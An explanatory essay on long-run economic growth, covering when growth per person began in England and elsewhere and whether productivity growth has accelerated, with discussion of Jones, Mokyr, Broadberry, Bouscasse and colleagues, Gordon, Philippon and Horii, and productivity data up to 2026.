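Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, combined ideas and fertility in one model and compared it with historical data starting in 25,000 BC. In the model, more people produce more ideas, as in Kremer's loop, and parents choose how many children to have. Higher wages at first let poor parents support more children. Later, higher wages mean that parents give up more income for time spent raising children, so they have fewer. Roodman considers this the most thorough attempt of its kind to match a model to the data.

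The loop between people and ideas could not by itself reproduce the timing and size of the move to modern growth. Jones found that the most important factor was that property rights and similar institutions raised the share of output that went to inventors. When inventors can keep more of the value of their ideas, more people spend their time inventing. Growth in this model accelerates gradually, and institutions add to the acceleration.

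Nobody recorded what share of output inventors received in 1500, let alone in the Stone Age. A rising share makes the simulation fit, but so could anything else that made people more inventive, such as better schooling or science. Jones's result is stronger evidence that population growth alone was not enough to cause the escape than that property rights were the other cause.

### Science and craft

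The economic historian Joel Mokyr looks to changes in knowledge to explain the escape from Malthus. Mokyr (2018) describes growth before the Industrial Revolution as "slow, intermittent, and reversible". People invented many useful techniques but usually didn't know why they worked. They could not easily tell which variations were worth trying, so improvement tended to run out. Scholars who studied nature also had little contact with people who made things.

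Mokyr argues that this changed in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Natural philosophers began to measure carefully, repeat experiments and publish results that others could use, and skilled craftsmen could turn those results into working machines. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, for example, used the weight of the atmosphere to push a piston into a vacuum, which experimenters had shown to be possible in the previous century. A hundred years later, the effort to understand steam engines helped to create the science of heat, which engineers used to design better engines.

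Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires. The prize committee explained that inventions can keep building on one another only if people know why things work as well as that they work, and stressed his argument that a society must be open to new ideas and allow change. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction, in which new products drive out old ones. Kremer had cited their 1992 model as one of those implying that a larger population innovates faster.

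In terms of Kremer's equation, Mokyr is describing a rise in what each person contributes, or in how much existing technology helps with the next invention. His account is compatible with a one-time rise in the growth rate, if science and craft combined once, or with continuing acceleration, if each still strengthens the other. Mokyr does not provide an equation for estimating the size of the effect.

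The usual objection is that the cotton industry, which grew faster than almost any other in the early Industrial Revolution, needed hardly any science. Its spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s required ingenious mechanics and skilled woodworkers. Mokyr can reply that this burst of invention, unlike earlier ones, did not fade. By the second half of the nineteenth century, chemistry and electricity were creating industries that no craftsman could have started by trial and error, so his account is strongest for the decades after growth had begun.

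## When growth per person began: England and other economies

Whether schooling, coal, property rights or science came early enough to start modern growth depends on when growth started. England has some of the fullest early records of any country, but historians still date the start of its growth anywhere from the fourteenth century to the nineteenth.

### From a take-off to a slow climb

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's pioneering national accounts, *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962), showed growth speeding up sharply in the late eighteenth century, as cotton mills and ironworks spread. Between 1982 and 1992 the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of that growth. Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to adjust money incomes for inflation (Crafts 2019). *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues 2010)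 explains a different fault in Walther Hoffmann's well-known index of industrial production. Hoffmann had figures for industries that made up only 56 per cent of industrial output, and he scaled up all their weights to represent the whole. This almost doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which were growing much faster than the industries without figures. Crafts and Harley left the weights of cotton and iron alone and scaled up only those of the other industries with figures.

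For example, if cotton and iron were 20 per cent of industry and grew by 6 per cent a year, while everything else grew by 1.5 per cent, industrial output would grow by 2.4 per cent. Hoffmann's method would give cotton and iron a weight of 36 per cent and put growth at 3.1 per cent.

Slower growth during the Industrial Revolution also implies that Britain was richer when it began. Historians estimate earlier incomes by working backwards from those of the mid-nineteenth century, which they know fairly well. Taking half a percentage point off the growth rate for fifty years raises the estimate of income at the start by 28 per cent. British incomes must therefore have grown a good deal before the country had factories.

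Crafts later revised the estimates again after learning that far more people worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. This meant that output per industrial worker must have grown faster than he thought in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

Estimates of English income per person going back to the thirteenth century conflict. Gregory Clark added up wages, rents and income from capital, and found no lasting gain per person before about 1800. Broadberry and colleagues added up what England produced. For crops, they multiplied acreage by yields and subtracted seed and fodder, using medieval manor accounts, lists of the goods farmers left when they died, and account books kept by later farmers. Wheat yields after subtracting seed fell from 8.5 bushels an acre in the 1270s to 6.5 in the 1450s, then rose to 14.4 in the first decade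 of the eighteenth century and 28.2 in the 1860s. For industry, they tracked products including tin, iron, coal, wool and hides. They relied more on guesswork for services, assuming that housing and domestic service grew in step with population.

By this method, output per person grew by 0.20 per cent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, which more than doubled it, and by 0.48 per cent a year in Great Britain between 1700 and 1870, which doubled it again. The book that followed, *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), also estimates that output per person doubled before 1700. Output per person rose after the Black Death and again after 1650, but was roughly flat from 1450 to 1650.

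### A day's pay and a year's income

Clark's wages are payments for a day's work, and most historians had turned such wages into yearly incomes by assuming that everyone worked 250 days a year in every period. Ian Blanchard's figures suggest that some medieval workers worked only 165 days a year, and Hans-Joachim Voth's suggest that people worked as many as 330 during the Industrial Revolution. A labourer who worked those hours and earned the same real wage per day in both periods would have earned twice as much per year in the second, but a series of day wages would show no growth.

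Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the 250-day assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year. Many of these men received board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued it as a fixed basket of goods that provided 2,500 calories a day, plus linen, candles, fuel and rent. The resulting annual incomes rose after the Black Death, lost some ground after about 1550, and then grew from the end of the sixteenth century with only minor interruptions until the late eighteenth. They follow output per person much more closely than the older wage series does. (They were still low. Only in the nineteenth century could an unskilled man's pay keep a wife and three children at the standard of that basket.)

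Dividing annual income by the daily wage also gives an estimate of how many days people worked each year. The estimate is fewer than 150 days at the medieval low point and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. By this estimate, much of the early growth in output per person came from working longer, the "industrious revolution" that Jan de Vries had described, rather than from higher productivity.

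The division works only if men hired by the day and men hired by the year earned about the same in total. That is doubtful just after the Black Death, when labour was scarce, day workers could bargain, and custom and law held down yearly pay. Humphries and Weisdorf tried giving day workers a premium of 25 per cent at that date, shrinking to 5 per cent by 1700, and the long-run trend of incomes hardly changed. The basket is a harder problem, because cash made up less than a fifth of yearly pay before the Black Death. The rest of the estimated real income is the same basket every year, which must flatten the early part of the series. When Humphries and Weisdorf used a more modest basket for years when cash pay was low, the early growth became stronger.

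Day wages have other faults. Broadberry and colleagues doubt that the workers whose pay rose sharply and then fell sharply in the late Middle Ages were typical. The economic historian Judy Stephenson found that many of the day rates in London building accounts are what contractors charged their clients, and that the workers received 20 to 30 per cent less. These rates would therefore overstate builders' pay, and would also distort its growth if the percentage gap changed over time.

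### Productivity growth from about 1600

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson plotted real daily wages in England against population for each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. Until the early seventeenth century, the points move up and down a single downward-sloping line, as plagues and recoveries pushed population and wages in opposite directions. After that, population and wages begin to rise together, which fixed land and unchanged methods can't explain.

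The sloping line is a labour demand curve, the relationship between the number of workers and the wage that employers will pay. With the Malthusian production formula and competition between employers, the wage W is a fixed share of output per worker. With A again for productivity, L for labour and α for the land share, this means that

log W = constant + log A − α × log L.

More workers move the economy down the line, and higher productivity shifts the line upwards. Once the slope is known, productivity can be calculated from wages and population.

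Measuring the slope is difficult because population also responds to wages, so Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which cut population for reasons unrelated to wages. They left out the 1350s because a law of 1351 had capped wages at their level before the plague. Their slope is 0.70 before any allowance for capital. At that slope, population growth of 50 per cent with no change in productivity would cut wages by a quarter. If wages rose by 10 per cent despite the same population growth, productivity must have risen by 46 per cent.

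They allowed a break in productivity growth to fall in any decade between 1550 and 1800, and the most likely date was 1600. In their simplest version, the probability that the break came before 1640 was 59 per cent, and before 1680 it was 73 per cent, leaving a 27 per cent chance that productivity growth started later. The evidence for 1600 is stronger in the fuller versions. They fixed the date of the second break at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimating it.

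| Productivity growth per decade | Before first break | First break to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, land share constant | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, land share falling after 1760 (preferred) | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Preferred version, with changing working days | about 0% | 3% | 6% |

The estimate of zero growth has a margin of error of about 1 per cent a decade either way, which includes the 0.4 per cent implied by Kremer's world population figures. England before 1600 may therefore have been improving as slowly as everywhere else.

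These results contradict Clark's productivity series, which is the hardest of the English estimates to believe. In his series, England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity rose 95 per cent between 1500 and 1850. They traced part of the difference to an error in Clark's 2010 series that made productivity seem to drop by over a fifth between the 1540s and the 1550s. Robert Allen separately estimates that productivity in farming alone rose 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850.

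The conflict with the output series is harder to settle. By 1700 England had somewhat more people than at its medieval peak, and Broadberry and colleagues estimate that they were about twice as rich as people had been then. If that is right, productivity must have roughly doubled, because the amount of land was fixed. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, found strong productivity growth in Britain after the Black Death, when Bouscasse and colleagues found none.

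Longer working years explain only part of the gap. In the version that allows for changes in the number of working days, productivity rose by about a third between 1600 and 1700. With the extra capital this would attract and a working year a third longer than in 1270 (a guess), output per person would have risen by roughly 60 per cent. Either the output series exaggerates medieval growth or builders' wages understate it. Both sources show a change in England by the second half of the seventeenth century.

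A start in 1600 would count against the view of Douglass North and Barry Weingast that secure property rights after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundations for growth. In the simplest version of the estimate, productivity grew by 4.2 per cent a decade from 1640 to 1680 and by 4.5 per cent from 1680 to 1810, so the revolution made little visible difference, though it may have helped to keep growth going. Possible earlier causes include Henry VIII's confiscation of monastery land, the spread of printing and literacy, and overseas trade. London also grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. All of these happened at about the right time, so the date alone is not enough to identify the cause.

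### Coal and the size of the second break

The preferred estimate for the years after 1810, 5 per cent a decade, is less than a third of the estimate with a constant land share. The two differ because they imply different effects of population growth on wages. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With the old slope of 0.70, that increase alone would have cut real wages by 57 per cent. Wages rose, so a calculation that keeps this slope yields very fast productivity growth. With the weights that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for 1860, the slope is 0.45, and the same increase in population would have cut wages by 42 per cent.

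They used rents to estimate how quickly land was losing importance. Competition between tenants gives landlords a share of output equal to α, land's weight in the production formula. After 1760 the amounts of labour and capital grew enormously but rents rose only modestly, so α must have fallen. Since the weights were changing, they measured changes in productivity by comparing how much the same land, labour and capital would produce under one decade's formula and the next decade's.

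Tony Wrigley estimated that England and Wales used eleven times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and that nearly all the increase came from coal.

The same figures cast some doubt on the timing. Coal's share of all energy rose from a tenth in 1560 to half in 1700 as people burned it in place of wood. Nobody had yet built a useful steam engine. Bouscasse and colleagues kept the land share constant until the 1760s, so if coal had been making land less important since 1600, some of the 2 per cent a decade that they credit to productivity was due to coal.

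Their weights are also hard to reconcile with what workers earned. They put the weight of labour before 1760 at 0.23, so workers paid according to the formula would have received less than a quarter of output. Humphries and Weisdorf put labour's share between 60 and 80 per cent for most of the period. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that landlords get a share smaller than α when land and labour are poor substitutes, which narrows the gap. The figure of 5 per cent is less certain than the date of 1600, because the speed at which α fell after 1760 depends on how output was divided, while the slope measured from the Black Death does not.

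England's productivity growth rose more than fivefold around 1810 if the land share stayed constant, or two and a half times if it fell. In the second case, the margins of error for growth before and after 1810 (1 to 4 per cent and 3 to 8 per cent a decade) overlap. Because the switch to coal was itself a technical advance, the larger figure is at least as relevant to whether technological progress accelerated.

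### Why wages stood still while industry grew

Builders' real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity was rising. The stagnation lasts a few decades longer in other wage series. Economists call this stagnation Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that the capitalists had taken the gains.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause in wage growth to rising population. Between 1740 and 1860 the population grew by an average of 10.4 per cent a decade, which would lower wages by about 7 per cent a decade under the earlier relationship between the two. The pause ended as coal made land less important and extra workers depressed wages less.

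People were working more days, so their yearly incomes rose even though daily wages were flat. If births and deaths respond to income, this could explain the population boom, which flat daily wages alone could not. When Bouscasse and colleagues fed actual wages and working days from 1740 onwards into the version of their model with changing working days, it reproduced most of the rise in population to 1860.

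In Allen's account, capital plays a larger role. New techniques raised the demand for machines and buildings while capital was scarce, so its owners took a growing share of output. They invested their profits, and wages rose once the stock of capital had caught up with the workforce. Allen did not think profits explained everything, and wrote that "Engels' pause looks like Malthus' dismal science come true".

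One way to compare the two accounts is to check whether labour's share of output fell. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that it fell from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to less than 60 per cent during early industrialisation, then recovered to 65 per cent. They took the level for 1800 from Allen, so only the changes in the share are independent evidence. Much of the fall happened before there were many factories, which suggests that new machines were not its only cause. Population growth better explains why daily wages stagnated, but a shift towards profits probably made the stagnation worse. Families who worked more days a year still had rising incomes, but they had less free time.

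### Holland, Italy and growth that faded

Other countries got richer before England did. In 1300 Italy and Spain had much higher incomes per person. The Black Death raised incomes in Italy, Holland and England, but Broadberry and Zhai find that only the Dutch and the English stayed permanently richer as their populations recovered. The Netherlands caught up with Italy and overtook it between the 1540s and the 1620s, as its overseas trade grew. Its incomes then largely stagnated but did not fall back to their old level.

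Italy and Spain also had bursts of growth, but each was followed by a period of shrinking, and neither country was clearly richer in 1800 than in 1300. Italy's decline was mostly relative, since it stagnated while other countries overtook it. Broadberry and Zhai's figures for France, Germany, Sweden, Poland and Portugal also show no upward trend over those five centuries.

North-west Europe differed from the rest as much in how rarely incomes fell as in how fast they rose. In *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that British recessions tended to get smaller after about 1670, as the economy became more varied and less dependent on the harvest.

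The historian Jack Goldstone uses the term "efflorescences" for long spells of prosperity that eventually fade, such as those of ancient Rome and Song China. England between 1600 and 1800 might easily have been another. Its productivity grew by roughly 3 per cent a decade if the number of working days changed, which was only enough to double real wages in the long run. Someone living in 1750 could not have distinguished England's growth from Holland's a century earlier.

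As land became less important and productivity grew faster, the wage at which population growth would absorb all further gains climbed, and by 1860 it was more than five times the actual wage. English wages could therefore keep rising for generations before population growth stopped them.

### China and the Great Divergence

In 2000 the historian Kenneth Pomeranz called the gap in living standards that opened between Europe and Asia the "Great Divergence". Earlier historians thought Europe had pulled ahead by 1500 or even 1300. Pomeranz argued that the Yangtze delta, China's richest region, was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800, and that it was unfair to compare the whole of China with a small rich country in Europe. The countries did differ greatly in size, with 138 million people in China in 1700 and 1.9 million in the Netherlands.

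Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, tested this with estimates of Chinese output since 980 and put the start of the divergence at about 1700. In that year output per person in China as a whole was 55 per cent of that in the richest European country. They assumed that China's leading region was always 75 per cent richer than the country as a whole, based on a comparison for the 1820s. This puts the leading region at 96 per cent of the richest European country's level in 1700. If the region had been only 50 per cent richer than China as a whole in that year, it would already have been 17 per cent behind.

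Runzhuo Zhai has since estimated the delta's output directly from local records, and Broadberry and Zhai report broadly similar results. Output per person in the delta was about half the Dutch level in the 1820s. Pomeranz has accepted a date in the eighteenth century.

The near equality of 1700 was partly due to war between the Ming and Qing dynasties, which had killed a large part of the delta's population and left more land for each survivor, much as the plague had done in England. When population grew again, farmland did not keep up and output per person began a long decline. Britain's population also began to grow again after 1700, but its output per person kept rising. Broadberry, Guan and Li regard this simultaneous rise as the start of modern growth, because output per person in England's two earlier spurts had risen while population was falling.

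The Chinese figures are rough. The economist Peter Solar noticed that the first version of the estimates implied a government share of output as high as 35 per cent in the early fifteenth century. Correcting this lowered estimated incomes under the Ming by an average of 14 per cent, but changed the estimates for after 1690 by only about 2 per cent. The evidence for a divergence during the eighteenth century is therefore much better than that for equality before it.

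### Starting dates and the meaning of "about 1800"

Sustained growth in output per person began at very different times around the world. The dates below are approximate, and those outside Europe are based mostly on Maddison's figures.

| Economy | Start of sustained growth | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1650–1700 | A rise after the Black Death, then two flat centuries |
| Netherlands | 1800s | Rapid growth from the 1540s to the 1620s, then mostly stagnation |
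| Most of the rest of western Europe | After 1800 | No trend since 1300 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | By 1820–1870 | Few usable figures |
| Latin America | After 1870 | Almost no growth in 1820–1870 |
| Japan | After 1868 | Slow growth, enough to overtake China as a whole in the eighteenth century |
| China and India | After 1950 | Falling output per person in the eighteenth century |

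Most of sub-Saharan Africa is hard to place, because its early figures are guesses and growth there stalled for decades after the 1970s.

Modern growth is usually said to have started about 1800, a date that fits daily wages in England best. Daily wages recovered a little in the seventeenth century, stagnated in the eighteenth, and rose steeply only after 1800. Yearly earnings, by contrast, had been growing since the late sixteenth century, largely because people worked more.

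The date is a century or more too late for the start of growth in British output per person, although growth did pick up between 1780 and 1801 and again after 1830. It is about two centuries too late for the first sustained growth in productivity, but may still be right for a large increase in the rate of that growth, depending on how one counts coal.

The year 1800 is, if anything, slightly early as a starting date for growth in world output per person. Great Britain had 6.2 million people in 1700, about one per cent of the world's population. If they were twice as rich as the average person and their incomes grew by half a per cent a year, they would have raised world output per person by only 0.01 per cent a year. World growth became visible after 1820, once output per person was also growing in North America and the rest of western Europe.

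## Whether growth has accelerated since 1870

World output per person grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913, more than twice as fast as in the previous half-century. If technological change has been accelerating all along, growth should have kept speeding up after 1913. The world average can't show whether technological change has accelerated, because it also rises when poor countries adopt machines and methods that rich ones already have. Frontier economies, which already use the best available technology, cannot grow this way, so their record is better evidence of how fast technology advances.

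### Frontier growth and catch-up

Britain was at the frontier for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States has been there since about 1900. American output per person has grown an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Maddison's figures give these annual rates by period.

| | 1820–1870 | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 | 1973–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
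| United States | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| United Kingdom | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Western Europe | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Japan | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| World | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

American growth picked up after 1870, sped up again after 1950, and then returned to roughly its rate of 1870–1913. Horii (2023) found in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that American output per person grew at a nearly constant rate from 1830 to 2018, averaging 1.58 per cent a year. British growth more than doubled after 1950, but by then Britain was over a quarter poorer than the United States and had room to catch up.

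Japan is an example of how catch-up growth ends. Its output per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to more than two-thirds in 1973. Its growth rate then fell by almost three-quarters, and in 2001 its output per person was still only three-quarters of the American level.

Catch-up can make world growth accelerate for decades even if growth at the frontier stays the same. Suppose the world has two equally populous countries, one eight times as rich as the other. The rich country grows by 1.7 per cent a year and the poor one does not grow at all, so world output per person grows by 1.5 per cent. Then the poor country starts growing by 5 per cent a year. It catches up after 65 years, and as its share of world output rises, world growth climbs to more than 3 per cent. Once it has caught up, world growth falls to 1.7 per cent.

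### More researchers, no faster growth

Steady growth at the frontier is surprising, as Charles Jones pointed out in 1995, because research effort has increased so much. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth was no faster. In the leading models of the time, productivity growth was proportional to the number of researchers, so growth should have risen from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent.

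Jones replaced those models with the equation that Kremer had used in an early form, but with the number of researchers (R) in place of population. Dividing it by productivity (A) gives

growth rate = k × R^ψ / A^(1−φ).

ψ again measures the effect of numbers, and φ the effect of existing technology. The older models had in effect set φ at 1. When φ is below 1, each percentage gain in technology is harder to achieve than the last. Past inventions may raise φ by giving researchers better tools, or lower it by using up the easiest ideas. Jones thought zero was the most natural value, and Horii quotes him describing φ = 1 as "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns".

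Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured the effect directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the amount of research effort. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The doubling time has barely changed, but maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by the same factor.

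That fall is small compared with the progress made over the same period. Doubling every two years for 42 years multiplies the number of transistors by about two million. If ψ is 1, a φ of 0.8 would account for an 18-fold fall in research productivity over that range.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years, a fall of about 5 per cent a year. Output per person grew by less than 2 per cent a year, so each 1 per cent of progress raised the research needed for the next by about 3 per cent. That implies a φ of about −2.

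Alexey Guzey and colleagues objected that the result depends on treating constant percentage growth as normal. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) explains their point using the same chips. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added each year, each researcher now achieves far more than in the 1970s. On the figures above, the yearly addition has grown about two-million-fold and the number of researchers 18-fold, so the addition per researcher has grown more than a hundred-thousand-fold.

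This changes what "harder" means but does not affect Jones's original argument, because more research still has not brought faster percentage growth. Poor measurement of research is a bigger problem. Formal research budgets cover only part of inventive work, and hardly any figures exist from before the Second World War. If firms moved tinkering from workshops into laboratories, measured research would rise faster than actual effort, and estimates of φ would be too low.

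### When the number of researchers stops growing

When φ is below 1, productivity can grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. The table shows the consequences for several values of φ, with ψ set to 1. The last column starts from productivity growth of 2 per cent a year at the time research effort stops growing.

| φ | Source of the value | Long-run growth if research effort grows by 1% a year | Growth 50 years after research effort stops growing |
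|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Computer chips | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | Kremer's model | 1.7% | 1.25% |
| 0 | Charles Jones's "most natural" case | 1% | 1% |
| −2 | The American economy | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because people's decisions to do research produce the growth but population growth sets its long-run rate. Research effort can grow faster than population for a long time, as a larger share of people become researchers and countries such as China and India train more of them. But that share can't exceed 100 per cent, and the United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s. Charles Jones therefore predicts in his later work that growth will slow permanently and eventually fade to zero.

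Roodman points to evidence that fits this theory poorly. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while economic growth per person stayed roughly constant. Defenders of the theory can reply that Americans use ideas from everywhere, and that the rising share of researchers made up for slower population growth. That is probably true, but it would mean that growth stayed steady for two centuries partly by coincidence.

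In Kremer's model of a Malthusian economy, extra output supports a larger population, and the extra people more than make up for the growing difficulty of invention. With his values, a 10 per cent improvement in technology raises technology's growth rate by a third. The growing difficulty of invention therefore does not rule out accelerating growth, if something again makes the number of researchers grow with output.

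### Gordon's exceptional half-century

Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that progress at the frontier sped up and then slowed. By his estimates, American output per hour grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 per cent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Output per person varied less (1.8, 2.4 and 1.8 per cent), because people used part of the mid-century gains to work fewer hours.

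Gordon attributes the half-century of fast growth to electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and chemicals. These changed almost every part of daily life, and many of the changes, such as no longer having to carry water from a well, could happen only once. Computers transformed offices, communication and entertainment after 1970, but did much less to change how people eat, travel or heat their homes.

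The inventions came several decades before the fastest growth, much of which Gordon places between 1928 and 1950. He attributes the delay to the time it took to perfect the aeroplane and television and to equip factories with more powerful electric machines. The economic historian Alexander Field calls 1929–1941 the most technologically progressive years in American history.

Price indexes miss many gains from new goods, but this could explain the slowdown since 1970 only if they now miss considerably more than they used to. They also missed gains from electric light, antibiotics and cars, and measured growth has slowed by more than one percentage point a year. Gordon's evidence that growth slowed is stronger than his argument that it cannot speed up again, because inventions are hard to foresee, and nobody in 1900 could have listed the ones that would raise output per hour in 1950.

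### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon accepts that percentage growth has fallen but denies that progress has slowed. He argues that total factor productivity (TFP) usually rises by the same amount each year, not the same percentage. An index that starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 a year grows by 2 per cent at first. After fifty years it has reached 2, so the same 0.02 rise is only 1 per cent. Productivity also rises by a constant amount each year in Jones's equation when φ is zero and the number of researchers is constant.

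For the United States, Philippon sets TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year. To test whether growth is linear or exponential, he fits each model to 1947–1983 and uses it to predict 1984–2019. At 0.0245 a year, the index reaches 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. If TFP had instead kept growing at its average percentage rate for 1947–1983, it would have reached about 3.5 in 2019. The actual figure was about 2.8.

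He also compared ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019. The additive model did better in every country, and the exponential model's average errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger.

Even when TFP rises by constant amounts, incomes rise by ever larger amounts, because higher productivity makes it worth giving each worker more machines. If capital has a weight of 0.3, output per hour eventually grows about 1.4 times as fast as TFP in percentage terms, though its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

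The size of the yearly addition has rarely changed. Philippon finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1933, using British data before 1890 and American data after.

| Start of period | Productivity growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 (Britain) | 0.35% | 0.2% in 1830 |
| 1830 (Britain) | 0.8% | 0.5% in 1914 |
| 1890 (start of American data) | 1.7% | 1.0% in 1933 |
| 1933 (United States) | 3.3% | 0.9% in 2019 |

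Philippon does not count 1890 as a break, but when the British and American indexes are both set to 1 in that year, the yearly addition is about three times as large in the American data. Either growth at the frontier sped up when the United States took the lead from Britain, or the two series are not comparable. The British series is only a rough proxy. Philippon calculated it from output per person by assuming that hours of work never changed, although the English working year was getting longer.

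The figure of 3.3 per cent for 1933 is also uncertain. Philippon gives a yearly addition of 0.057 from a starting level of 1.75, which would bring the index to about 6.7 in 2019. But he says it reached about 8. Reaching 8 would require a yearly addition of about 0.07, and so growth of just over 4 per cent in 1933.

On this account, each new group of technologies starts faster growth than the last one did, and growth then slows. Philippon estimates the chance of a break at 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, or 5 to 10 per cent in any decade, although three breaks are very few to estimate a probability from.

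The date of an invention also matters less in the additive model. If the boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, Philippon calculates, American output today would be twice as high under exponential growth, because the early gains would have multiplied everything that followed, but only about 15 per cent higher under additive growth. He finds the smaller figure far more believable. He argues that a better microscope may help chemists discover medicines, but growth is exponential only if those medicines in turn help people build better microscopes.

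### How strong the case for additive growth is

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the claim more formally. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 per cent chance of being right, then updated that probability according to how well each model had forecast productivity ten years ahead. They allowed each model's trend to change as data arrived. American data up to 1960 did not clearly favour either model, partly because of the break in the 1930s. By 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to 100 per cent, although it had dipped briefly in the 2000s.

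The result was the same for most other countries, but not for Ireland, and the evidence for China was ambiguous. Ireland's output figures are notoriously unreliable, and the trend in China's productivity changed around 1980, much as America's had around 1930. The National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper states the main finding only for the United States, where Jones and colleagues call growth "conditionally additive".

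The test compares only two models, so a very high probability for one means only that it is much more probable than the other. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a model in which productivity curves upwards slightly. They also found that professional forecasters' predictions look additive, but this adds little evidence because forecasters who lower their expectations whenever growth disappoints would produce the same pattern.

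A deeper difficulty is the choice of productivity measure. Economists can measure productivity as a multiplier on all inputs or on labour alone. If one measure grows at a constant percentage rate, so does the other. But if the all-input measure rises by constant amounts, the labour measure rises by increasing amounts, so a finding that growth is "additive" reflects the choice of measure as much as technology itself.

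The yearly additions to productivity are constant only if productivity includes gains from better education. When Philippon removed those gains from one American series, the additions shrank somewhat over time. Schooling can't keep rising indefinitely as it did in the twentieth century, so future additions may shrink as well.

None of these objections supports the claim that growth has accelerated. The exponential model fails because it predicts too much growth after 1983, and a model with a steadily rising growth rate would have predicted even more.

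### New goods and steady growth

Horii questions whether steady percentage growth shows that anything in the economy is growing exponentially. National statisticians compare the quantities of each good in two neighbouring years at the same prices, rather than adding up cars, haircuts and telephones directly. They calculate the growth rate between those years, then link many such rates into one long series, in which the goods that matter in 2000 may differ from those that mattered in 1900.

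Suppose that half of all spending goes on goods less than ten years old. As these goods become cheaper or better, the quantity people buy, adjusted for quality, rises by 4 per cent a year. The quantities of older goods don't change, so measured output grows by 2 per cent a year. Ten years later, these new goods are old, and the same number of newer ones account for half of spending. Output can keep growing by 2 per cent a year for ever, although purchases of each good grow for no more than ten years and the number of new goods per decade never rises.

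Horii's model works only if old goods keep losing their share of spending, as candles and typewriters did. Growth can then continue even if the population is constant and earlier discoveries don't help produce new ones, which avoids the pessimistic conclusion of Charles Jones's model. The model also offers an alternative to Philippon's account of declining growth, because measured growth could stay steady without repeated technological revolutions. Horii proves that such an economy is possible but has not shown that the actual economy works this way. His model also weakens the link between measured growth and well-being, because 2 per cent growth may not bring the same benefit once many goods have been replaced.

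### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth is currently good by recent standards but no higher than its long-run average. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), which matches the bureau's average since 1947.

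Single quarters are much less informative. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualised growth of 3.6 per cent for that quarter, after 1.4 per cent in the second and 0.8 per cent in the first. Average growth also depends on the starting date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated growth of 2.7 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but 2023 is a favourable starting point because growth picked up then.

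Averages over longer periods can test whether growth is additive. Philippon's yearly addition to TFP for the private sector is 0.0276. The table shows the growth in output per hour that this implies, using a capital weight of 0.3, next to the averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Additive model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
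| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 1.3% | 2.1% |

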